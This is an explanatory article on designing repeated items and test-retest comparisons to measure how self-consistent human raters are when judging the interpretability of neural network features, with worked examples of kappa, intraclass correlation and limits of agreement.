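# Measuring the consistency of human judgements of interpretability with repeated items and test-retest comparisons

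## What an interpretability judgement is and what makes it consistent

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of numerical units. Nobody programs these units one by one, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they do. The field that tries to do this is called interpretability. Its products include sets of photographs that strongly activate a unit, short verbal labels for what a unit responds to, and maps of the parts of an input that led to a decision. Because these are made for people to read, researchers recruit people to judge them. They use the judgements to compare how easy two models are to understand, or how much two explanation methods help.

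An interpretability judgement here is one person's answer about one feature or one explanation on one occasion. A feature is a unit or direction inside a network that responds to some pattern in the input, such as striped fur or legal phrasing. Because the answer serves as a measurement, we can ask whether a second measurement matches the first.

### Ratings, predictions and descriptions

The most direct way to collect a judgement is to ask for a rating. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three people rate the readability of 200 language model features from 1 to 5. The raters saw the words that most activated a feature and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They scored the two sets separately and had up to five minutes per feature. Words could be related by topic, grammatical role or form. Raters can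 also judge an explanation of a feature instead of the feature itself. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowdworkers looked at the ten images that most activated a neuron and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each of four descriptions fitted most of the images.

A prediction task tests whether people can predict what activates part of a network, instead of asking for their opinion. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used such a task to study feature maps, which are groups of units that apply one filter across a whole image. In the main version, participants see nine images that strongly activate a feature map and nine that activate it least, then choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The task is forced-choice,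 meaning participants must pick one of the two photographs, so guessing is right half the time. Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials when the example images were synthetic, and in 92% when they were ordinary photographs.

In free description, people say in their own words what a unit responds to. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) showed crowdworkers the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and asked them to summarise in one sentence what the regions showed. Three different people described each of about 20,000 units. The published samples include "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". Whether such answers count as the same depends on how the sentences are compared. The study used BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations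 of their words, and average agreement between describers was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. These scores can't be converted into a percentage of matching answers, so descriptions are the hardest of these judgements to check for consistency.

### Raters, items and repeats

A rater is anyone who gives such an answer, including a participant in a prediction task. An item is the thing judged together with everything shown beside it on the screen. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* acknowledges in its appendix that it is unclear which images to show raters and how to show them, and that the choice may affect the results. Borowski and colleagues gave different participants different photographs for the same feature map to draw a more general conclusion. Two of their participants could therefore give different answers about the same feature map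 because they saw different photographs.

A repeated item is one that the same rater sees again without warning. At the end of their first experiment, for example, Borowski and colleagues had each participant repeat six randomly chosen trials for each type of example image. A test-retest comparison compares a rater's first and second answers. How closely they match is the rater's self-consistency, which many papers call intra-rater reliability. Agreement between raters, or inter-rater reliability, is how closely different people's answers to the same item match.

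Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who wrote a standard textbook on the coding of texts by human readers, distinguishes stability, reproducibility and accuracy in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. Stability, which repeated items measure, is whether one person can repeat their own coding of the same material. Reproducibility, which he calls "replicability" there, is whether different people working independently from the same instructions produce the same data. Accuracy is correspondence with a trusted standard.

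Stability is the weakest of the three. Reproducibility suffers when raters are inconsistent with themselves or differ from one another, and accuracy suffers for both of those reasons and also when all raters share a bias. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, therefore recommend reproducibility as the strongest kind that researchers can usually test. Repeated items are still useful because poor agreement between raters has more than one possible cause. The raters may hold firm but different views, or each may be close to guessing, and a study that collects every answer only once cannot tell these cases apart. Low self-consistency also damages both reproducibility and accuracy, as Amidei (2020) notes in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*.

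Measuring accuracy requires known correct answers, which Krippendorff observes rarely exist; if they did, there would be little point in paying people to code the data. Forced-choice tasks are an exception because the network's activations determine which photograph is correct, so a researcher can check a participant's choices for stability, reproducibility and accuracy. There are no comparable correct answers when people rate how interpretable a feature is on a scale from 1 to 5.

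### Consistent raters who disagree, and consistent raters who are wrong

An invented example shows how a judgement can have one of these properties without another. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, study the neuron's example images and then choose between a photograph of sheep in a meadow, which is correct, and a photograph of an empty lawn. They face the same choice again a week later. The table gives each rater's first and second answers in four possible outcomes.

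| | Ana and Ben match each other | Ana and Ben differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Each repeats the earlier answer** | Ana: sheep, sheep; Ben: sheep, sheep | Ana: sheep, sheep; Ben: lawn, lawn |
| **Each changes the earlier answer** | Ana: sheep, lawn; Ben: sheep, lawn | Ana: sheep, lawn; Ben: lawn, sheep |

In the top right cell, both raters are perfectly self-consistent but never agree with each other. Ben has probably concluded that the neuron responds to grass, and he will keep choosing the lawn however often he sees the item. In the bottom right cell, the raters also disagree on each occasion, but neither has a settled answer. If the study had stopped after the first week, the data in the two cells would have been identical.

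Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, drew up a similar grid for people who label text. They proposed reading the top right cell as a sign of real differences in perspective and the bottom right as a sign of ambiguous items or poor work. They expected the bottom left to be rare, since raters who keep changing their minds should agree with each other only by chance, through some systematic error, or because general opinion has shifted. The proposal is plausible, but their own test did not support it. When trained researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, the labels did not explain the levels of agreement. The grid therefore records what raters did, but explaining why they did it requires further evidence.

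If Ana shared Ben's theory about grass, all four answers in the top left cell would become "lawn". Self-consistency and agreement between the raters would still be perfect, but every answer would be wrong. The answer key would show the mistake here, but if the raters had given ratings from 1 to 5 instead, nothing in the data would show it.

### What a true score can mean

Classical test theory, the statistical framework that psychologists built for examinations, expresses the relation between an answer and the thing behind it in one equation:

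X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Nobody can observe T or E directly, so the equation has no content until someone defines them. According to Brennan (2021), in *Measurement Models*, most treatments define T as the expected value of X over replications of the measurement procedure, which is the average one would approach by repeating the measurement many times. This definition makes E average zero, so the zero average is not evidence that raters' mistakes cancel out.

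The definition suits interpretability because it doesn't require any fact outside the judgements themselves. Francis Edgeworth applied the same idea to marking student essays in 1888. He treated the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgement, and each critic's departure from it as error. A feature's true score can likewise be defined as the expected average answer across all the raters and occasions a study might have used.

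The size of a rater's error depends on whether a replication means a rating by someone else or another rating by the same person. Suppose a feature for wading birds would average 3.1 across all raters. A keen birdwatcher would average 4.2 if she rated it many times, and today she gives it a 5. Her error is 1.9 measured against the average for all raters, but 0.8 measured against her own average. The other 1.1 is a lasting personal difference. Showing her the feature again can reveal the momentary part of her error but not the lasting part, because the lasting part affects both ratings.

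Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores (X) that comes from true scores (T), or σ²(T)/σ²(X). We can't observe T, but we can estimate this ratio by having raters score the same items twice. Suppose that the true scores don't change between sessions, and that the errors in the two sessions have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other and with the true scores. Then the two sets of scores share only T, so their covariance equals the variance of T and their correlation equals the reliability. If true scores have a variance of 0.6 and errors a variance of 0.4, the two sessions will correlate at 0.6. When both sessions come from the same rater, however, T is that rater's own expected answer, including personal leanings, so the correlation usually overstates how well one person's rating captures what raters in general would say about the feature. A rater who remembers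 the earlier answer violates the assumption of uncorrelated errors and raises the correlation further.

Validity, which is separate from reliability, is whether the score measures what the researchers say it measures. An error that nearly all raters share, such as a habit of marking down any feature that responds to texture rather than to a familiar object, shifts the expected answer. This makes it part of T, so a reliability estimate does not count it as error.

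Li and colleagues list several ways to examine validity. A measure should correlate with an accepted measure of the same quality (concurrent validity) and with other candidate measures of it (convergent validity), and much less with measures of something else (divergent validity). They treated their human ratings as the accepted measure, and the best automatic readability score on the input side had a rank correlation of 0.56 with them. They point out that random error in either set of scores lowers such a correlation, so a measure has to be reliable before anyone can show it to be valid. Their three raters agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.81, but the study reports no second ratings by the same person, so we don't know how much momentary noise in the human ratings lowered the 0.56 correlation.

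### Measures that resemble self-consistency

Li and colleagues list test-retest reliability, subset consistency and inter-rater reliability as aspects of reliability. Their test-retest figures are for automatic measures, not human judgements. They computed each measure twice on the same features and correlated the results, with 0.9 as the minimum acceptable value. Most of the measures were deterministic, so they were bound to pass. The one that fell short uses a language model to write an explanation of a feature and then to guess the feature's activations from it. They suggest that random sampling of the model's words may be the cause.

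An algorithm's stability is different from a rater's self-consistency. A program that returns the same explanation on every run is perfectly stable, but raters may still change their minds about that explanation from week to week. If the program runs again between a rater's sessions and produces different images or wording, the rater sees a new item and may reasonably judge it differently. A researcher who wants to measure self-consistency therefore has to save the first display and show it again unchanged.

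Subset consistency brings in Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for the internal consistency of a questionnaire. For a total made up of J parts,

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the parts / variance of the total)

The parts are usually questions. Suppose that a rater responds to four statements about each of many features, such as "I understand what this feature responds to" and "I could explain it to a colleague". If the responses to each statement have a variance of 1 and every pair of statements correlates at 0.8, alpha is 0.94. It is high because the responses to the four statements rise and fall together from feature to feature within one sitting. A week later the rater might favour quite different features on all four statements, and alpha would still be 0.94. Li and colleagues applied the formula to batches of text instead of questions, and alpha was below 0.9 for three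 of their automatic measures.

Researchers sometimes calculate Cronbach's alpha with raters in place of questions. Hayes and Krippendorff object that alpha then does not measure agreement. If one rater gives three features the scores 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, alpha is 1 even though the raters never give the same feature the same score. They do accept alpha as a measure of the reliability of an average over raters.

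Some studies also check whether a rater's answers fit together. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* discarded a response if the description that a worker picked as best was not among those the same worker had rated highest. This catches careless clicking, but it only compares answers given within the same minute. Amidei proposes a consistency check as a cheaper substitute for retesting when raters compare items in pairs. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. With ties allowed, 13 of the 27 possible answer patterns for three items pass, so the score has to account for the fact that a rater choosing patterns at random would pass about 48% of the time. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a rater would give the same answers again, because they can put three features in one coherent order today and a different coherent order next month.

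## How repeated items are built into a study

Suppose a researcher asks each rater to score 200 features for interpretability from 1 to 5, and has time to show each rater 20 of them twice. The researcher must decide which 20 to repeat, how long to wait, how to arrange the second showing and what to tell the rater. Each decision can raise or lower the measured self-consistency even if the raters' actual consistency is unchanged.

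### Which items to repeat, and how many

Suppose half of the 200 features are clear, and raters repeat their score on these 90% of the time. The other half are confusing, and raters repeat their score on these only 50% of the time. Self-consistency for the whole set is 70%, but a researcher who repeats only clear features will measure 90%, and one who repeats only confusing features will measure 50%.

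The choice of repeated items also affects the correlation between sessions. In the earlier example, true scores with a variance of 0.6 gave a correlation of 0.6. If the repeated features are all about equally interpretable, their true scores might have a variance of only 0.2, and the correlation would fall to 0.33 even though the error variance is still 0.4. Repeating only the best and worst features raises the correlation.

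A random draw avoids this on average, but 20 random features can still include too many easy ones. A safer method is to group the features by the rater's first score, then draw at random from each group in proportion to its size. Covering every score also matters because some features receive a 5 partly through a momentary error in their favour, and their second score can only stay the same or fall. If the researcher repeated only those features, the raters would seem to have become stricter.

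If the rater's first scores are not available in time, another measure can define the groups from which repeats are chosen. For example, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people judge how alike two chatbot answers were. They chose three repeats per rater from different ranges of computed similarity. Each repeat had left and right reversed and came after at least 12 other items.

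A few repeated items give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency. A rater who would give the same answer on 80% of repeats in the long run has a 26% chance of doing so on all six of six repeats and a 10% chance of doing so on three or fewer. If 20 such raters each see six repeats, the 120 comparisons estimate the group's average consistency with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, assuming the comparisons are independent. A few repeats per rater can therefore be enough to estimate a group's consistency, but they are a poor basis for deciding which raters to exclude.

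### How long to wait

A rater who remembers the first answer can repeat it. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) examines how often this might happen, using a web survey of 115 current and former students. An early question asked how easy they found it to deal with important problems in life, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, the researchers showed the question again, asked whether participants remembered their answer, and had them reproduce it or give their best guess.

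Overall, 60% gave exactly the same answer, including 66% of people who said they remembered and 49% of people who said they did not. The second group could match only by luck or because their opinion had not changed, so the researchers took the difference of 17 percentage points as the effect of memory. That estimate is rough because only about 39 people said they did not remember, which gives the difference a standard error of about 10 points. People with firm opinions may also be more likely both to remember an answer and to arrive at it again independently, which would exaggerate the effect.

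Filler items, the items between the two showings, may help people forget. A 1990 Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris estimated that memory effects would disappear after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on similar subjects, but only after 80 minutes if they were not. In an interpretability study, the fillers are similar because they are other features judged on the same scale. However, when Schwarz and colleagues replicated parts of the Dutch study, recall did not decline between 11 and 30 minutes, and a one-minute task designed to interfere with memory did not reduce it.

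Much longer gaps weaken memory but don't necessarily remove it. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) repeated the exercise with 3,809 members of a German online panel after four months. People reproduced their exact answer 34% of the time when they claimed to remember it and 27% of the time when they did not. They also recalled answers from the ends of the scale better, at least for questions about beliefs and attitudes. If the same is true of interpretability ratings, 1s and 5s seem consistent partly because they are easier to remember.

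Radiologists who read the same scans under two conditions may also remember them from the first reading. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 68 such experiments in which memory could have affected the results. Of these, 46 reported a gap between readings, and the median gap was 14 days. Haygood and colleagues recommend a gap of seven weeks where possible, partly because an earlier study had found no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. The length of the gap may matter less for questionnaires. Schwarz and colleagues cite an experiment on health questionnaires in which test-retest reliability was much the same after two days as after two weeks.

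The time between repeats also affects which inconsistencies they can detect. Repeats within one session catch slips, guesses and wavering between neighbouring scores, but they miss anything that stays constant during the session. For example, a rater might decide on Monday that a feature responding to stripes counts as interpretable, and on Thursday that stripes are too vague. Repeating the item on Monday would produce matching scores, while repeating it on Thursday would reveal the change. A gap of several months can reveal slower changes in standards, but by then the rater may have learned more about neural networks, so a different answer may reflect better understanding rather than unreliable judgement.

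A second session also requires participants to return. The 39 radiologists in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* all returned after about seven weeks and rated the same 160 images. Anonymous crowdworkers are harder to bring back, and those who return may be more careful than those who do not.

Researchers can combine short and long gaps between repeats. In *Individual Contrast Preferences in Natural Images*, the experiment had five parts of about 100 images each. Ten images appeared twice within each part, and another ten appeared in all five parts. Comparing the two kinds of repeat can show how much consistency is lost between parts, although people are also more likely to become familiar with an image they see five times.

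Repeating a whole task is a test-retest comparison only if the same people take part. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) includes a task in which at least 68 people classified each of 20 tweets, and researchers ran it five times at weekly intervals. Each person could take part only once. The results can therefore show whether a new panel gives the same answers as an earlier one, but not whether the same person would give the same answers twice.

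### Practice, fatigue and feedback

By the second showing of an item, the rater is more practised and perhaps more tired. Practice can change the standard a rater applies. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists judged the quality of abdominal scans, and their dislike of one type of processed image grew as the reviews went on. Fatigue may make answers more erratic, or lead a rater to choose 3 whenever a feature takes effort to judge.

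These effects are strongest when all the repeats come at the end of the session, as they did in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Scattering the repeats through the session and giving each rater a different random order is better. The researcher can then look for drift using the features that each rater sees only once. Because the order is random, early and late features should receive the same average score, so a rater whose average falls from 3.4 in the first half to 2.9 in the second has probably become stricter. Without that check, the same shift would look like noise in the repeats.

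Raters should not know which items will be repeated, because a rater who expects a test of consistency has a reason to memorise answers. Schwarz and colleagues cite research in which about half of the participants had a strong preference for being consistent. It is uncertain how much this affects the results. They also describe an experiment in which people repeated cognitive tasks after three weeks, with different instructions about using their memory of earlier answers, and recall did not seriously inflate test-retest reliability. Still, keeping quiet about the repeats takes no extra work, and the researcher can ask afterwards whether raters noticed any.

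Feedback distorts measured consistency more than memory of one's own answer does, because it replaces that answer with the correct one. If a forced-choice task shows the correct photograph after every trial, a rater who remembers the feedback will answer every repeat correctly, so their first and second answers will match only when the first was correct. Someone who got 70% right at first will appear 70% self-consistent, even if they would have repeated every answer without feedback. Feedback on other trials about the same feature can also reveal the answer. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving feedback only in a practice round, on features that do not appear in the main study.

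### Exact repeats and fresh examples

Showing new example images for the same feature makes a repeat harder to recognise. An exact repeat tests whether the rater gives the same answer to the same display, while new images also test whether that answer holds for a different sample of what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to wheels, but the first set of images happens to contain only bicycles. A rater who scores it 5 as a "bicycle feature" may reasonably score it 3 when the second set includes a steering wheel and a clock, because the images have changed.

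People may still recognise a repeated item when it is shown with a new image. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, showed radiologists chest X-rays and then, at least a day later, different X-rays of some of the same patients. The 33 readers in the main analysis said they remembered 50% of the returning patients, but also 20% of patients they had never seen. They correctly recalled a patient's invented name or place in the sequence in only 5 of 396 cases. The study did not test whether they remembered their diagnoses, so it doesn't show how much this sense of familiarity would affect a repeated rating.

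A smaller change alters the display but not the content. In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, a pathologist read tissue images in three sessions more than 14 days apart, with the images in a different orientation each time. For features, the equivalent would be to rearrange the example images on the screen.

A study can include both exact repeats and repeats with fresh images. If raters match on 80% of exact repeats and 65% of repeats with fresh images, part of the gap comes from the change of images and part from memory, since an exact repeat is easier to recognise. A longer delay before the repeat should reduce the part due to memory. Half of the raters should see one group of features with fresh images and the other group unchanged, while the other half see the reverse. This counterbalancing prevents a difference between the two groups of features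 from being mistaken for an effect of the images. Haygood and colleagues found that 22 of their 68 experiments used a similar method to balance the order of conditions.

### Swapped sides and catch trials

A rater who presses the left-hand key on every trial gives perfectly consistent answers to exact repeats. In a forced-choice task, swapping the two photographs on the repeat reveals this pattern, because the same key now selects the other photograph. Catch trials, which have an obvious answer, also reveal it. The table shows the expected results for five invented raters, assuming that the correct answer is on the left in half of the catch trials and that attentive raters always choose it.

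| Rater | Matches on exact repeats | Matches with sides swapped | Correct on catch trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses at random on every trial | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows half of the answers and guesses at random on the rest | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Knows half of the answers and presses left on the rest | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Holds a firm but wrong theory of each feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |

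Catch trials test attention, so they identify the first two raters but none of the others. Repeats test whether an answer is stable, including on hard items where an attentive person may be guessing. If the sides are swapped on half of the repeats, the researcher can compare how often answers match with and without the swap, and a large difference points to a preference for one side. Catch trials should not count towards self-consistency, because almost everyone repeats an obvious answer.

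Swapping sides does not help with ratings, since a rater who always presses 3 will still match on every repeat. Only catch trials with different correct answers, or a lack of variation in the scores, will reveal the problem. Qiu and colleagues gave each rater two catch pairs of identical texts, for which the correct similarity score was always 5. A rater who always pressed 5 would have passed both catch trials and matched on every repeat, although their scores on the other pairs would have revealed the problem.

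### Duplicate images in the SALAMI study

The SALAMI dataset, a collection of manuscript images with legibility scores, illustrates these choices. *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (Brenner and Sablatnig, 2021) reports scores from 20 researchers experienced in reading original manuscripts. The 250 images showed 50 manuscript regions, each 60 millimetres square, in five processed versions. Participants drew boxes around any text they could see and rated how much of it was readable, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (at least 80%). Areas outside the boxes counted as 0.

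The images came in five batches, each with one version of every region. The researchers duplicated one randomly chosen image per batch, so a participant who finished the study rated five images twice. Each participant saw the images within a batch in a different random order. Before the main task, everyone practised on five images from the last batch, so those images reappeared as late as possible.

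Participants drew different boxes each time, so the researchers could not compare the boxes directly. Instead, they divided each image into 900 squares of 2 by 2 millimetres and gave each square the rounded average score of its pixels. For each square in a duplicated image, they took the absolute difference between its two scores. They counted only squares that scored above 0 on at least one showing, because large areas of blank parchment would have made everyone look consistent. The difference was zero in 62.2% of the squares, and the mean difference was 0.469 points. Among squares whose score changed, the average change was about 1.2 points.

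Brenner and Sablatnig describe this as high agreement, but squares inside one box share a single rating, so thousands of squares may reflect only a few decisions. The evidence also comes from at most 100 pairs of images. Part of the error comes from how participants draw the boxes. If a participant rates a line of text 4 both times but draws a slightly smaller box the second time, the scores for the squares at the edge drop from 4 to 0. Scores from different participants varied more in such border areas than elsewhere, which suggests that where participants place the edges affects the results.

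Memory could have had the opposite effect. The paper does not report the delay between duplicates. If each duplicate appeared in the same batch as its original, participants probably saw the two within minutes of each other, since they took a median of 12.4 seconds per image. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same experts would agree with themselves a month later.

### Inferring consistency without repeats

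Amidei's proposal avoids the second showing altogether. Tired or distracted raters may relax their standards, and Amidei argues that repeats make this worse by lengthening the task. His alternative uses transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Raters compare all three pairs in a set of three items, with ties allowed, and the researcher counts how many sets follow the rule. The score corrects for the 48% of sets that would pass by chance:

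K = (P − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48)

Here P is the proportion of sets that pass. A rater who passes on every set scores 1, and a rater who passes on two sets out of three scores 0.36.

The method assumes that raters apply one fixed criterion, but they may not do so when asked "Which feature is easier to understand?" A rater might prefer A to B because its images look more alike, B to C because it is easier to name, and C to A because it responds to a more familiar object. These preferences form a circle, but the rater could give the same answers next week. Amidei accepts that the method works poorly for broad criteria and cannot be used on ratings from 1 to 5.

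The chance correction also assumes that a careless rater uses all three responses equally. Someone who calls every pair a tie breaks no rule and scores 1. Someone who picks at random but never calls a tie will pass on 75% of sets and score 0.52. If the task does not allow ties, the correction must use a chance level of 75%, which Amidei considers too high for the method to be useful.

Even with a careful rater and a fixed criterion, a transitivity check misses most small inconsistencies. Suppose a rater's settled order is A, B, C. A slip that reverses A and B gives the order B, A, C, and one that reverses B and C gives A, C, B, both of which are still transitive. A single slip makes the answers intransitive only if it reverses A and C, the pair that is easiest to tell apart. If the rater slips on 20% of comparisons between neighbours and 5% of comparisons between A and C, only about 7% of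 sets will be intransitive. Yet if the researcher showed the rater A and B twice, the two answers would differ 32% of the time. Amidei illustrates the method only with invented answers, so it provides no evidence of how closely the method's scores follow those from real repeats.

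## How to score a rater against their own earlier answers

Suppose a rater scores ten features for interpretability from 1 to 5 and scores the same ten again some weeks later. The table shows both ratings and their difference, d, the second rating minus the first.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
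| Second rating | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| d | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Five ratings stay the same and five move by one point. Depending on the measure, this rater's self-consistency is anywhere between 0.37 and 0.86.

### Exact agreement and kappa

Exact agreement is the proportion of items the rater answers the same way both times, here 5/10 = 0.50. It doesn't measure the size of each change, so it would still be 0.50 if the five changed ratings had moved from one end of the scale to the other. It also doesn't correct for chance, and a rater who answers at random will sometimes repeat a rating.

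Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) to compare two raters, but the two sets of answers can also come from one rater on two occasions. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, pair each of the ten first ratings with each of the ten second ratings, regardless of which feature they belong to. Of the 100 pairs, 21 match, so p_e is 0.21. A rater who gave out the same numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s in each session, but assigned them to features at random, would match this often on average. Kappa is therefore (0.50 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.37.

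Kappa treats the ratings as unordered categories, so a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added partial credit for near misses, one of many extensions that Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) review in *Beyond kappa*. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the difference:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed d²) / (average d² expected by chance)

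The average observed d² is 5/10 = 0.5. Across the 100 pairs, the average squared difference is 3.18, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.18 = 0.84. With squared weights, a one-point change counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-point change, and this rater never moves by more than one point. Linear weights, which use the size of the difference without squaring it, give 0.65. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the paper also reports the weights.

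### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of ratings follow a straight line. If x is the first rating, y the second, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For the ten features, the correlation is 13.4 / √(16.1 × 15.6) = 0.85. The line can have any upward slope and any starting point, so the correlation doesn't change if the ratings all shift by the same amount or the rater spreads them more or less widely. A rater who scores three features 1, 3 and 5, and later 2, 3 and 4, gets a perfect correlation of 1 despite changing two of the three scores.

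In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) object to using correlation to measure agreement. One of their examples compares two ways to estimate the age of newborn babies in weeks of pregnancy. The correlation was 0.85, the same as for the ten features, yet babies estimated at 35 weeks by one method ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other.

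The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a ratio of variances. Two of its several versions matter most for repeated ratings. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, label them ICC(C,1), for consistency, and ICC(A,1), for absolute agreement. "Consistency" here has a narrower meaning than self-consistency, because a rater can be stricter or more generous in the second session by the same amount for every feature and still count as consistent. The "1" means that the figure describes a single rating rather than an average of several.

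ICC(C,1) = σ²(features) / [σ²(features) + σ²(residual)]

ICC(A,1) = σ²(features) / [σ²(features) + σ²(sessions) + σ²(residual)]

The variance between sessions comes from a general shift, and the residual variance comes from changes that differ from feature to feature. To estimate both versions, researchers use mean squares, which come from an analysis of variance. With two sessions, these are easy to compute by hand:

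- MS_F, for features, is twice the variance of the features' average ratings: 3.25.
- MS_S, for sessions, is n/2 times the square of the average d, where n is the number of features: 5 × (−0.1)² = 0.05.
- MS_E, for the residual, is half the variance of d: 0.272.

The estimates are then

ICC(C,1) = (MS_F − MS_E) / (MS_F + MS_E) = 0.85

ICC(A,1) = (MS_F − MS_E) / [MS_F + MS_E + (2/n)(MS_S − MS_E)] = 0.86

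The consistency ICC, like the correlation, ignores a general shift in ratings, but it falls when their spread changes. It is 0.80 for the rater who scored three features 1, 3, 5 and then 2, 3, 4. In principle ICC(A,1) cannot be larger than the consistency ICC, but its estimate can be slightly larger when the average ratings in the two sessions differ by less than random error would produce.

The choice of ICC version can change the result a great deal. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, computed the ICC for a single rating in three ways from the same data, in which four judges scored six targets. The consistency version gave 0.71, the agreement version gave 0.29, and a third version, meant for studies where different judges rate each target, gave 0.17.

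Koo and Li (2016) say in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that researchers should always choose absolute agreement for repeated ratings by one person, because repeated measurements would be meaningless if they didn't agree. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) recommend the same for health questionnaires in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*. They reason that patients whose condition is stable should get the same score twice, so a systematic change is of interest.

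Interpretability studies don't always need to measure absolute agreement. If a researcher only ranks features within a single session, a rater who is one point stricter in another session would produce the same ranking. Shrout and Fleiss defend the consistency version on similar grounds when one judge supplies all the ratings for a correlation. Absolute agreement is the right choice when researchers mix ratings from different sessions or compare them with a fixed cut-off. It is also the safer default, because others may use the ratings in ways the original researchers did not plan.

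### Error in rating points

Kappa, correlation and the ICC have no units. The within-rater standard deviation expresses inconsistency in points on the rating scale, as the typical distance between one rating and the average that the same rater would give over many repeats. *Statistics Notes* (1996), a short article in the British Medical Journal, gives the formula for two measurements per item:

s_w = √(Σd² / 2n) = √(5/20) = 0.5

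The 2 is there because each difference contains the error of two ratings. The same article multiplies s_w by 2.77 to get the repeatability, which is 1.4 points here. Two ratings of the same item should differ by less than this 95% of the time. Since ratings are whole numbers, changes of 0 or 1 would be normal for this rater and changes of 2 would be unusual.

A single s_w suits the whole scale only if the error is about the same size everywhere on it. This may not be true of a rating scale with fixed ends. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of lecture notes, describes the same problem in laboratory tests that can't register very low concentrations of a substance. If both readings fall below the limit, their recorded difference is zero, and the test looks more precise than it is. Similarly, a rater who finds a feature extremely clear on Monday and very clear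 on Thursday may give it a 5 both times.

Bland and Altman's limits of agreement separate a general shift from scatter. The limits are

d̄ ± 1.96 s_d

where d̄ is the average difference and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between the limits. For the ten features, d̄ is −0.1 and s_d is 0.74, so the limits are −1.55 and 1.35. Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, but the limits were about −80 and 76 litres per minute, which was too wide for clinical use.

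They also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements, to see whether the error changes along the scale. Plotting it against the first measurement is misleading, because the highest first ratings tend to be lower the second time anyway. s_w and the limits don't show whether the error is small compared with the differences between features. An s_w of 0.5 is minor if the features range from 1 to 5, but serious if they range only from 3 to 4.

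### A uniform shift and a narrow range of features

Two variations on the example show what affects each measure. In the first, the rater becomes more generous and adds one point to each rating from the second session, ignoring the upper limit of 5, so two ratings become 6. In the second, the rater scores a different set of ten features, all similarly clear. Nine features get a 4 and one gets a 3 in each session, but the 3 goes to a different feature each time.

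| Measure | Original ratings | One point added to second ratings | Ten similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.84 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.11 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.11 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| Within-rater standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
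| Limits of agreement | −1.55 to 1.35 | −0.55 to 2.35 | −0.92 to 0.92 |

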